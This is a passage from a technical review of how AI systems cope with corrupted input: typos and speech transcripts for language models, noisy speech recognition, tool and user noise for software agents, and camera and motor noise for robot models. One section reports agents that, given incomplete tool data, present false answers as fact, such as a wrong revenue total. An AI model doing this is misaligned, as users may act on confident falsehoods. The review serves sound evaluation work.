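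Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, tested object detection on street video by comparing the true scene at each moment with the system's most recent output. Average precision, a detection score out of 100, fell from 38.0 when the stream waited for each result to 6.2 when it didn't. Better scheduling and forecasts of where objects would move raised the score to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of graphics cards, each no faster than the original, raised it only to 20.3. Adding more chips is less effective than using faster ones because it doesn't shorten the time needed for any single result.

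Methods that need less computation would help on any device. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) leaves the network unchanged and searches for a small correction to each input's internal features, which avoids gradient steps. It reports time and memory use on a Raspberry Pi 5. *BoTTA* (2025) measures memory, processor load and adaptation time on two small devices, since a fast enough method may still not fit in memory.

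Developers may also use faster hardware to run larger models and slower methods. In another Tempora test on the same RTX 4080, a vision transformer needed 98.5 ms per batch, while the ResNet-50 needed 38.7 ms. SPA, the most accurate adaptation method for the transformer without time limits, needed 588 ms. The transformer was 55.5% accurate without adaptation. Under hard deadlines, a method that served only half the batches could not beat that, because it would score at most 50% even if it classified every image in them correctly.

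## Typed, spoken and transcribed input to language models

Text usually reaches a language model in one of two ways. Someone types it, or someone speaks it and software turns the sound into text, sometimes rewording it on the way. Both routes add errors. Take the question "A box holds 12 pens. How many pens are there in 3 boxes?":

| Source | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Neighbouring key | A box holds 12 prns. |
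| Keyboard | Swapped letters | A box holds 12 pnes. |
| Keyboard | Lost space | Abox holds 12 pens. |
| Speech | Hesitations | So, um, a box holds, like, twelve pens. |
| Speech | Misheard word | How many pens are their in 3 boxes? |
| Dictation software | Rewritten sentence | How many pens are in 3 boxes of 12? |

The answer is still 36 in every case. But a slip that turned 12 into 13 would change the answer to 39, so it would not count as a corruption.

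### Typing and speaking compared

The typing errors that Hu and colleagues compared belong to HIVE, a suite of 17 changes to written questions that they released in August 2026. Six imitate typing and eleven imitate speech. To imitate speech without audio, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote each question as someone might say it in conversation or in a prepared talk. It then imitated dictation software by either tightening the transcript's wording or compressing it into textbook style.

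Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered every version using five random seeds, which produced about 550,000 scored answers. Three of the six benchmarks contain school mathematics problems, one contains programming tasks, and two are multiple-choice tests. For each benchmark, Hu and colleagues divided accuracy on the changed questions by accuracy on the originals, then took the geometric mean of the six ratios. The table gives the resulting relative loss. The last column covers only the questions that a language model judged to have kept their meaning.

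| Change | All questions | Meaning judged unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript compressed | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Transcript tightened (two rewriting models) | 7.0%, 8.1% | 5.5%, 6.4% |
| Conversational transcript, fillers deleted | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Conversational transcript | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Prepared talk | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Random wrong letter | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Neighbouring key | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Swapped letters | 2.8% | 2.3% |
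| Extra neighbouring key | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Doubled letter | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Lost space | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The six spoken versions lowered scores by 9.7% on average, and the six typing errors by 3.0%. Compression accounts for much of this gap, since without it the spoken average would be 6.8%. Compression lowered scores by 23 to 26 percentage points on the three mathematics sets, but by only 1.3 and 2.6 points on the multiple-choice tests. More generally, speech lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did when the model had to construct an answer, but not measurably more when it only had to choose one.

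Fillers such as "um" account for only part of the drop in accuracy on spoken input. Adding them to written questions lowered accuracy by 4.4%, but deleting them from conversational transcripts did not raise it. Hu and colleagues also examined 20 mathematics questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved in written form but not in conversational form. The model had misunderstood or dropped a fact in 11 cases, and none of the errors was in the arithmetic. For example, one problem was to find how many plays remain on two DVDs that each last for 1,000 plays. In the run-on spoken version, the model applied the limit of 1,000 to the pair instead of to each disc.

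Some of the smallest losses may be due to chance, because 7.5% of answers flip between identical runs, which can still shift an average over 25 runs by about 0.8 points. The 0.6-point loss from doubled letters on GSM8K, the best-known mathematics set, is within that range, but the 4.2-point loss from neighbouring-key typos is well outside it.

### How many errors a model tolerates

Hu and colleagues also varied the share of words with typing errors from 6% to 100%. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words had an error, then fell. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 30 to 40 points. Errors did more damage when several fell in the same word, which also makes the word harder for a reader to guess from context. Three errors in each of 20% of the words reduced accuracy about twice as much as one error in each of 50%.

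Their proposed cause involves tokens, the pieces of text, often whole words, that a language model processes. A misspelling can replace one familiar token with several unfamiliar fragments. For each kind of change, they calculated

survival = (original tokens still present) / (all original tokens).

Across 18 kinds of change to the input, the share of original tokens preserved had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect on accuracy. The share of new tokens had a correlation of only −0.28. Compression preserved 52% of the original tokens and reduced accuracy the most, while replacing words with homophones preserved 99% and barely reduced accuracy.

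Whether a word's token survives can't be the whole explanation. Swapping two letters usually breaks up the token just as a wrong letter does, but when each kind of error changed 15.7% of characters, wrong letters lowered scores by 23.8 points and swapped or doubled letters lowered them by 2.4.

The effect of losing tokens also depends on what information they carried. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, then swapped letters either in those sentences or in the facts needed for the answer. Errors in the needed facts lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 for errors in the irrelevant sentences. Token survival is therefore better seen as a rough measure of how much necessary information is hard to recover.

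### When the question has changed

HIVE never alters digits, but Zhu and colleagues allow errors in them. In their tests of four open models on GSM8K, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when an error changed a number, compared with 33% when it changed something else. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which looks just as valid, so a model that correctly solves the problem for 84 is marked wrong.

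This probably explains why the two studies rank typing errors differently. Swapped letters did less damage than neighbouring-key errors in HIVE, but more on GSM8K in the main test by Zhu and colleagues.

The overall size of the losses in that paper is harder to interpret. With errors in 10% of words, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell by 18 points when the typos were neighbouring keys and 28 when they were swapped letters. In a control experiment with the same model, benchmark and error rate, the drops were only 5 points and 1 point. The paper's experiments used different subsets of questions and different prompts, which evidently mattered more than the error rate.

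Dictation rewrites can also change the question. The judge in HIVE rated 94% of the prepared-talk versions as preserving the original question, compared with 89% of the conversational versions and 73% of the compressed ones. Among the questions that passed, the loss from compression is 14.9%, compared with 24.1% overall, so more than a third of that loss may come from changed questions. A dictation tool that drops a fact still fails the user, but a better language model could not fix that error.

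The 14.9% is itself uncertain, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which had also generated most of the rewrites. Hu and colleagues examined 20 conversational failures that had passed the judge, and three had changed in meaning. Moving the question in front of the facts caused a 3.0% drop on all items but a 23.3% drop on those that passed the judge, which is hard to believe because reordering changes no facts. Either very few items passed or the table contains an error.

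Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked the altered questions in *Brittlebench* more thoroughly. Three people labelled samples of the riskiest changes, and GPT-5 judged 2,400 altered questions and found only five that had lost necessary information, for example because the program that altered them had split the phrase "greater than". The typing errors they added also do not change equations. A lower score on the altered questions is therefore much more likely to be due to the model itself.

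### Frontier models and extra reasoning

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested two proprietary models from 2025 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured the loss from the most harmful of several changes to words, including typing errors, deleted small words and extra spaces. The average loss in these worst cases was 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and between 7.1 and 9.4 for the open models. Typing errors alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2%.

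The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed:

| Model | Test | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Neighbouring keys, GSM8K | 6.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Conversational transcript, GSM8K | 6.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Compressed transcript, GSM8K | 27.0 points | 33.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Word-level changes, six benchmarks | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
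| GPT-5.4 | Neighbouring keys, four benchmarks | 9.3 points | 14.7 points |

In HIVE, the source of the Qwen results, Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning restores typed input but not spoken input, because typing errors leave the original tokens in place. But the errors that reasoning repaired best were wrong letters, which destroy the original tokens. A simpler explanation is that reasoning lets a model work out a misspelt word from its context, but not recover a fact that a rewrite has removed. The test used only 164 questions and one small model, so this explanation is a hypothesis worth testing on larger models.

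The GPT-5.4 results from Zhu and colleagues are instead weak evidence that reasoning makes typing errors more harmful. The test used 100 questions from each benchmark, so the 5.5-point difference between the two modes has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The results are good evidence that reasoning did not remove the loss from typing errors in this test. GPT-5.4 is the newest proprietary language model in these studies, but OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

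Correcting the text first does not reliably restore accuracy either. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct misspelt questions before answering them. On GSM8K, this recovered half of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model changed facts in the passage while correcting it.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

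In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated typing errors based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. Their program puts errors in longer words more often, swaps letters only if different hands type them, and does not change numbers, including those written as words. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences with these errors to be natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 for errors that ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was the only language in which the keyboard-based errors did not seem more natural.

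One study tested 18 open models with errors in 10%, 40% and 70% of words. Accuracy fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on classification. The Qwen models' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest error rate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy hardly changed at the 10% rate, and even the mostly English-trained OLMo models lost less than 10 points at the 70% rate. Part of this contrast comes from guessing, because random answers would score about 33% on a test with three possible labels but close to zero on mathematics.

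Larger models within a family tended to lose less accuracy. With errors in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their accuracy and the largest lost 3.7%. Across families, size and accuracy on clean input are poor predictors of robustness. *LANTERN*, a 2026 test of small open models, found no clear link between size and robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models identified what a user wanted. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean input, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

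### Measuring noise in speech

Before a language model can answer a spoken question, it needs a transcript, unless it processes audio directly. Two physical effects make transcription harder. The first is background noise, which researchers measure by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (power of the speech / power of the noise).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels (dB), the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 0 dB they are equal. Reverberation also affects speech input. Sound reflects off walls and furniture, so each syllable overlaps with the ones after it. A common measure, RT60, is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In one office it was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls and 0.3 with sound-absorbing panels.

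The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words actually spoken. It can exceed 100%. If a recogniser turns a four-word command into ten unrelated words, it makes four substitutions and six insertions, for a word error rate of 250%.

### Distance, noise and movement

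Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, tested recognition of speech from across a room. They recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with one or two sources of noise. The same voices and sentences appear in every condition. Keeping the test audio private also prevents developers from training on it. These are the word error rates of the 15 leading systems:

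| Condition | Average | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No room effects or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, SNR of at least 14 dB | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The design changes one acoustic factor at a time, but the first step in this table adds both a room and noise, so that step doesn't separate their effects. The steps between the three noise levels are easier to interpret. Letting the speaker walk around added only 1.3 to 2.7 points at a given noise level. Systems that were almost equally accurate on clean speech differed by nearly 30 points at the lowest SNR, so a test on clean speech is a poor basis for choosing a recogniser for a noisy room.

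At the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, two small versions of OpenAI's Whisper had word error rates of 117% and 137%, mostly because they repeated phrases or invented sentences when little speech was audible.

Real recordings often combine several problems. For *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) simulated seven effects, including noise, distance, obstruction and dropped sections of audio, and combined two to five at a time into 54 plausible mixtures. They used these to train a new recogniser, Mega-ASR, from the existing Qwen3-ASR. The table gives word error rates on an older set of noisy recordings:

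| System | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.5% | 18.5% | 24.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 2.6% | 6.2% | 20.6% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.0% | 3.4% | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| Mega-ASR | 0.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 19.8% |

During training, Xie and colleagues saw that the model mostly confused individual words when its word error rate was below about 30%, but left out or invented large parts of sentences when the rate was higher. Training on heavy noise made the model somewhat worse at clean speech, so the researchers added a classifier that sends clean recordings to the original Qwen3-ASR.

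Recognisers can also adapt to noise during use, as image models do. Huang, Lin and Lee (2025), in *SUTA-LM*, updated an older recogniser on each recording separately to make its predictions less uncertain. On speech with random noise at 10 dB, this lowered its word error rate from 45.1% to 28.1%. They also tried rescoring, in which a separate language model helps choose among possible transcripts. On Spanish-accented speech, rescoring alone gave a word error rate of 15.4%, and adapting the recogniser first raised this to 16.5%. The best number of update steps was eight for the noise and one for the accent. Their method therefore chooses the number for each recording, and it had the lowest average error of the methods they compared.

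### Gaps filled from language habits

Many speech recognisers learn which words tend to follow one another. This helps when a sound is unclear, but it can also lead them to produce words that nobody said. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on speech with added noise, reverberation, inserted silence or missing sections.

Removing sections that made up 30% of the audio harmed transcription the most. On about 26,500 recordings, the smallest Whisper model tested added 51,797 words, or about two per recording, and 86% of them came from repeating the same phrase in a loop. Qwen3-ASR added only 1,353 words, but its word error rate still rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, so most of its errors must have been missing or wrong words.

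Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB raised Qwen3-ASR's error rate only to 7.4%, far below the 24.0% that Xie and colleagues measured at the same SNR. The two tests used different speech and noise, so SNR alone is a poor measure of how hard a recording is to transcribe.

Speech recognisers invent more words for some speakers than for others. On clean recordings, Whisper-large-v3 added about 10 words per 100 spoken in an Indian accent, and about one per 100 in a US accent. In one case it turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Such a transcript contains no misspellings that would help a language model detect the error. HIVE does not cover this kind of error, because its spoken questions never passed through a recogniser. Its figures therefore probably understate how much worse a model performs when people speak to it in a noisy place.

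## Agents and robots, whose errors affect later inputs

A classifier that mistakes a deer for a dog receives the same next photograph as if it had answered correctly, but a robot or software agent changes its later inputs by acting. A robot that knocks over a cup, for example, then receives an image of a cup on its side, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A software agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as databases, web services and file systems. It chooses each step based on text that includes its earlier calls and their results. An early error can therefore cause later ones, but the agent may also detect and correct it.

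### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task because the agent never repairs it. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, this gives

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% it would do so 90% of the time. The length of task that it completes half the time would grow from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues on these grounds that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish.

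Neither assumption holds exactly. Agents repair some of their errors, and an agent that repaired nine out of ten would succeed on the 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors. Errors are also not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

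The 37% figure can also be too low if errors cluster in a few tasks. An agent that got every step wrong in 1% of tasks and every step right in the others would get 99% of steps right on average and complete 99% of its tasks. Reliability per step doesn't determine success on a long task, so testers have to run the whole task.

### Noise tuned to disrupt agents

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added noise to existing agent tasks and tested 24 language models. Their user noise goes well beyond typing errors. It includes ambiguous, contradictory and irrelevant instructions, changes of topic, and requests that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise includes failed calls, results that are incomplete, wrong or misleading, and results padded with irrelevant text. These are the success rates on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks:

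| | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Max with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| o3 with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.2's loss of 20 points under tool noise is not an estimate of everyday loss, because the researchers tuned the noise to do harm. A language model G writes the noise, following instructions θ. The researchers repeatedly revised these instructions to find

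θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to the task remaining solvable,

where x is the original message or tool result and L is the loss of performance of a fixed reference agent A. They then used the same instructions for every model. This noise is therefore closer to an adversarial perturbation than ordinary corruption is, although nobody tuned it against each model separately. Wang and colleagues give o3 as an example of a reference agent. If they did use o3, the tuning found few weaknesses peculiar to it, because o3 lost less to tool noise on τ²-bench than any other model.

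Noise in the middle of a task did the most harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is still cautious early on and has few choices left near the end, but readily accepts bad information as fact in the middle. They also report that contradictory instructions are the most harmful kind of user noise and that ambiguity does little harm. But in their retail results, ambiguity lowered GPT-5.2's score by 18 points, compared with 14 for contradictions.

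The benchmark also has a stricter criterion for success, which requires a valid path as well as a correct outcome. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score of a run with T steps is

(final outcome correct) × (step 1 valid) × … × (step T valid).

This criterion excludes lucky successes, such as an agent that books the right flight after misreading the timetable. But a single wrong step caused by noise makes the whole product zero, even if the agent notices and corrects the mistake. The criterion is also sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of valid steps, 18% of flawless 20-step runs would fail. The paper doesn't specify whether its main results use this criterion or the ordinary one.

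Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models sometimes build elaborate explanations around the noise. Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five scored higher with it under tool noise on τ²-bench, and two scored the same. A user who expects faulty tools would therefore do at least as well with reasoning on.

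### Faults that give no warning

An error message from a tool at least signals that something is wrong. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares such visible faults with silent ones, in which the result has the right format but the wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with simulated tools. Temporary faults disappear when the agent tries again, while permanent ones require another route or, if there is none, stopping properly. In the rows marked "warned", the prompt includes a warning that tools may fail.

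| | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Without a warning, both models almost always failed when the fault was silent, even though a second call would have fixed a temporary one. Prompting helped a great deal. The warning raised Gemini's success with silent temporary faults more than sixfold and lowered its success on tasks without faults by only 2.5 points. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe replanning as a bottleneck that prompting doesn't solve.

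The warning can also come with the faulty result itself. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a monitor that attaches a note to a suspicious tool result on what is wrong with it and which tools could help. The monitor raised the average success rate of four models on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1%.

An agent that accepts bad data may also present a false answer as fact. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with real files and databases and a local web server. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs in all. Each task had another route to the answer. The table shows how runs ended for five of the fault types:

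| Fault | Correct | False answer | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates this problem, because the incomplete-data fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

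Agents with similar success rates can differ in how often they give false answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 62.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6%, but Haiku gave false answers in 19.0% and DeepSeek in 5.5%. This difference matters because a user can act on an admitted failure but may mistake a confident false total for a correct one.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combines advice from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, with code that compares the final answer with the tool results. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code could not catch the revenue error because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the tool returned. Detecting that error would require outside information, such as the expected number of rows.

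*ToolRobustBench* (2026) also found that corrupted tool results did the most harm, and that a high success rate without faults did not predict robustness. Its tasks have only one step, so the harm occurred without errors compounding across steps.

### Retry, switch or stop

If a tool fails at random, an agent that always retries can look skilled because the fault happened to clear. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) controls which response can succeed. In one scenario, the original tool remains usable, so retrying can work. In another, a tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the last, every route is blocked and the agent should stop and ask for help.

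Each call to an unblocked tool has a 40% chance of a fault, limited to five faults per task and two in a row on the same tool. Across seven models, each tested on ten sets of tasks, faults lowered the success rate in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 points, although some of the small losses could be due to chance.

The researchers tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Recovery notes in the prompt list alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often tasks have recovered from each fault. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing tasks in spite of faults. These are the results on 402 retail tasks that the researchers had kept out of training:

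| | No faults | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training and take far fewer resources to add. In this version, the system updates its estimates after every task based on whether the benchmark counted the task as a success, feedback that a deployed agent often lacks. On a larger set that includes the training tasks, notes with fixed estimates raised success from 23.2% to 37.8%, and notes with updated estimates raised it to 41.6%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on updating. The notes did not help with silent factual errors, where success fell from 33.8% to 29.2%.

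A 40% fault rate is deliberately severe. At a 5% rate, the original model completed 53.2% of tasks, and the model with both remedies completed 62.2%. If a task took ten calls, a 5% fault rate would put at least one fault in about 40% of runs. If the original model had failed all of those runs, it would have completed only about 39% of tasks, so it must have recovered fairly often.

All the faults are simulated. The underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping when a task is impossible, so the main evaluation excludes that scenario and provides little evidence about whether agents know when to stop.

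### Training agents in noisy environments

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents by reinforcement learning with both user and tool noise. At most half of the attempts at each task contained noise, and the rest were clean. The program compared success in the two groups and made the noise harder and more frequent when the gap fell below 5 percentage points. It also scored each attempt only against others in its own group. Otherwise, a good attempt under heavy noise could have scored poorly just because the clean attempts were easier.

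Averaged over the six task areas of AgentNoiseBench, success under noise was:

| | Before training | Same algorithm without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

More than half of each gain comes from ordinary training. Adding noise to the training contributes another 4 to 5 points, and the paper reports that it also improves results on clean tasks. However, the training noise and test noise fall into largely the same categories, including failed calls, incomplete results and contradictory instructions. ImageNet-C forbids training on its test corruptions to avoid this overlap. The results are good evidence that training can prepare agents for the kinds of noise their developers expect, but weaker evidence that it prepares them for unexpected kinds.

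### Robots with corrupted camera images

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, applied the standard image corruptions, including the four development types, to the cameras of simulated robot arms. The tasks come from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with four groups of tasks. Averaged over the groups, the success rates were:

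| | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70% | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 86% | 75% | 59% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96% | 77% | 58% | 40% |
| StableVLA | 97% | 89% | 81% | 67% |

StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with a different link between the parts that process images and language. The new link measures which image features vary together and suppresses those unrelated to the rest, on the assumption that noise is unrelated to the objects in view. A second path keeps the fine detail that precise movements need. Fu and colleagues did not train the model on the corruptions.

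Losses at severity 5 were larger on long tasks than on tasks that test spatial relations. StableVLA's success rate fell from 94% to 45% on the long tasks and from 96% to 82% on the spatial ones. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Success sometimes dropped abruptly as severity increased. With Gaussian noise, VLA-Adapter's success rate on object tasks was 97% at severity 3, 54% at severity 4 and zero at severity 5.

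Fu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot on four tasks. Software added the noise and blur, while the oil and the plastic cover were physically on the lens. The paper reports losses relative to clean images, which correspond to these average success rates:

| | Clean | Noise | Blur | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | 20.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 7.6% | 23.3% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
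| StableVLA | 60.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

StableVLA had the smallest average loss on every task, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust. But π0.5 completed more tasks with blur, oil or a cover, because its score on clean input was much higher. Each figure for oil and the cover comes from 40 trials, so the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 22 points, and neither model has a clear lead under those two conditions. StableVLA's advantage under noise is better supported, with 120 trials per model.

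### Restoring the image first

Another approach leaves the VLA unchanged and repairs each image before the model receives it. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a separate network on pairs of clean and corrupted frames. They tested it only in simulation. For π0.5 on long LIBERO tasks, success rates were:

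| | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 89% |
| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 87% |
| Black lines over a fifth of the image | 62% | 89% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% |

The recovery from 2% to 87% is large, but the restorer had trained on the same kinds of corruption and on frames from the same tasks. This matters for corruptions such as the black square, because the image contains no information about what the square hides. The restorer has to fill the gap using the rest of the scene and similar scenes it has seen. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it could add an object that isn't there.

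Restoration also lowered success rates in some cases. With it, π0.5's success rate fell by 8 points under Gaussian noise, and the smaller model SmolVLA's fell from 43% to 33% on clean images. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching the restorer on only when the system detects corruption.

In this simulation, the unrepaired π0.5 lost only 3 points under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. It lost 62 points on the real robot under noise of broadly similar strength, at severities 2 to 4. The tests used different tasks and differently trained versions of the model, but the gap is a reason not to assume that π0.5 tolerates noise in general.

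### Moved cameras and ignored instructions

Image corruption is not the most harmful change for these models. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, compared seven kinds of change on ten VLAs, again only in simulation. The average losses were:

| Change | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Camera position and angle | 62 |
| Robot's starting position | 60 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 |
| Arrangement of objects | 30 |
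| Lighting | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 |
| Background | 23 |

The ranking depends partly on how strong the researchers made each change. Several of the changes are not corruptions. For example, a robot that starts in a different position has to make different movements. Still, a developer who tested only noise and blur would miss the two largest losses.

A camera on the robot's wrist made OpenVLA-OFT much more robust. When the main camera's position changed, the version with a wrist camera lost 37 points and the version without one lost 79. Under noise and blur, they lost 20 and 44 points, respectively.

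The small loss from reworded instructions is partly misleading, because a model that ignores its instructions is unaffected by changes to them, just as a VLM that ignores the image is unaffected by blur. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object.

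### Noise on the movements themselves

Worn motors, poor calibration and bad connections can alter a robot's movements after the model has chosen them. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared this action noise with noise on the inputs, setting each as a percentage of its permitted range. In simulation, action noise at 2.5% of the range lowered the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to 52.4%. At 5%, π0 failed completely. Image noise greatly reduced success only at much higher percentages.

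However, the same percentage of noise isn't equally serious in images and actions. Image noise at 2.5% is barely visible and spreads over many thousands of pixels, whereas an action has only a few numbers, and each directly moves the arm. In a wider test with 17 disturbances, π0 averaged 44% success under the five kinds of action noise and 63% under the six kinds of image disturbance. But dead pixels lowered its success to 21%, below its score under any of the action noises. The finding that actions are the most fragile part therefore holds for the averages in this test, but not for every disturbance.

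Guo and colleagues explain the fragility by the way VLAs learn. A model trained only on recorded demonstrations has seen few situations that follow a mistake. Suppose it makes an error with probability ε at each step and never returns to familiar situations afterwards. An error at step t then spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of bad steps in a task of length T is approximately

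ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2,

as long as εT is small. With ε = 0.001, this gives about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step one. If the robot recovered after each bad step, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1 and 0.2. Being able to recover thus matters more the longer the task is.

Their remedy, also called RobustVLA, trains the model on the most damaging small changes to its actions and on varied disturbances to its inputs. In simulation, this raised the average success rate from 63% to 90% under image disturbances, but only from 44% to 53% under action noise.

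The tests also included a real arm, with disturbances to its motors, cameras, surroundings and spoken instructions. On one task, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed trials after training on 25 demonstrations and in 65.0% after 100. RobustVLA, which was trained with disturbances, succeeded in 92.5% after 25 and 95.0% after 100. More demonstrations made π0 more robust, but even with 100 it succeeded far less often than RobustVLA did with 25.

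## Whether synthetic corruptions predict behaviour in real conditions

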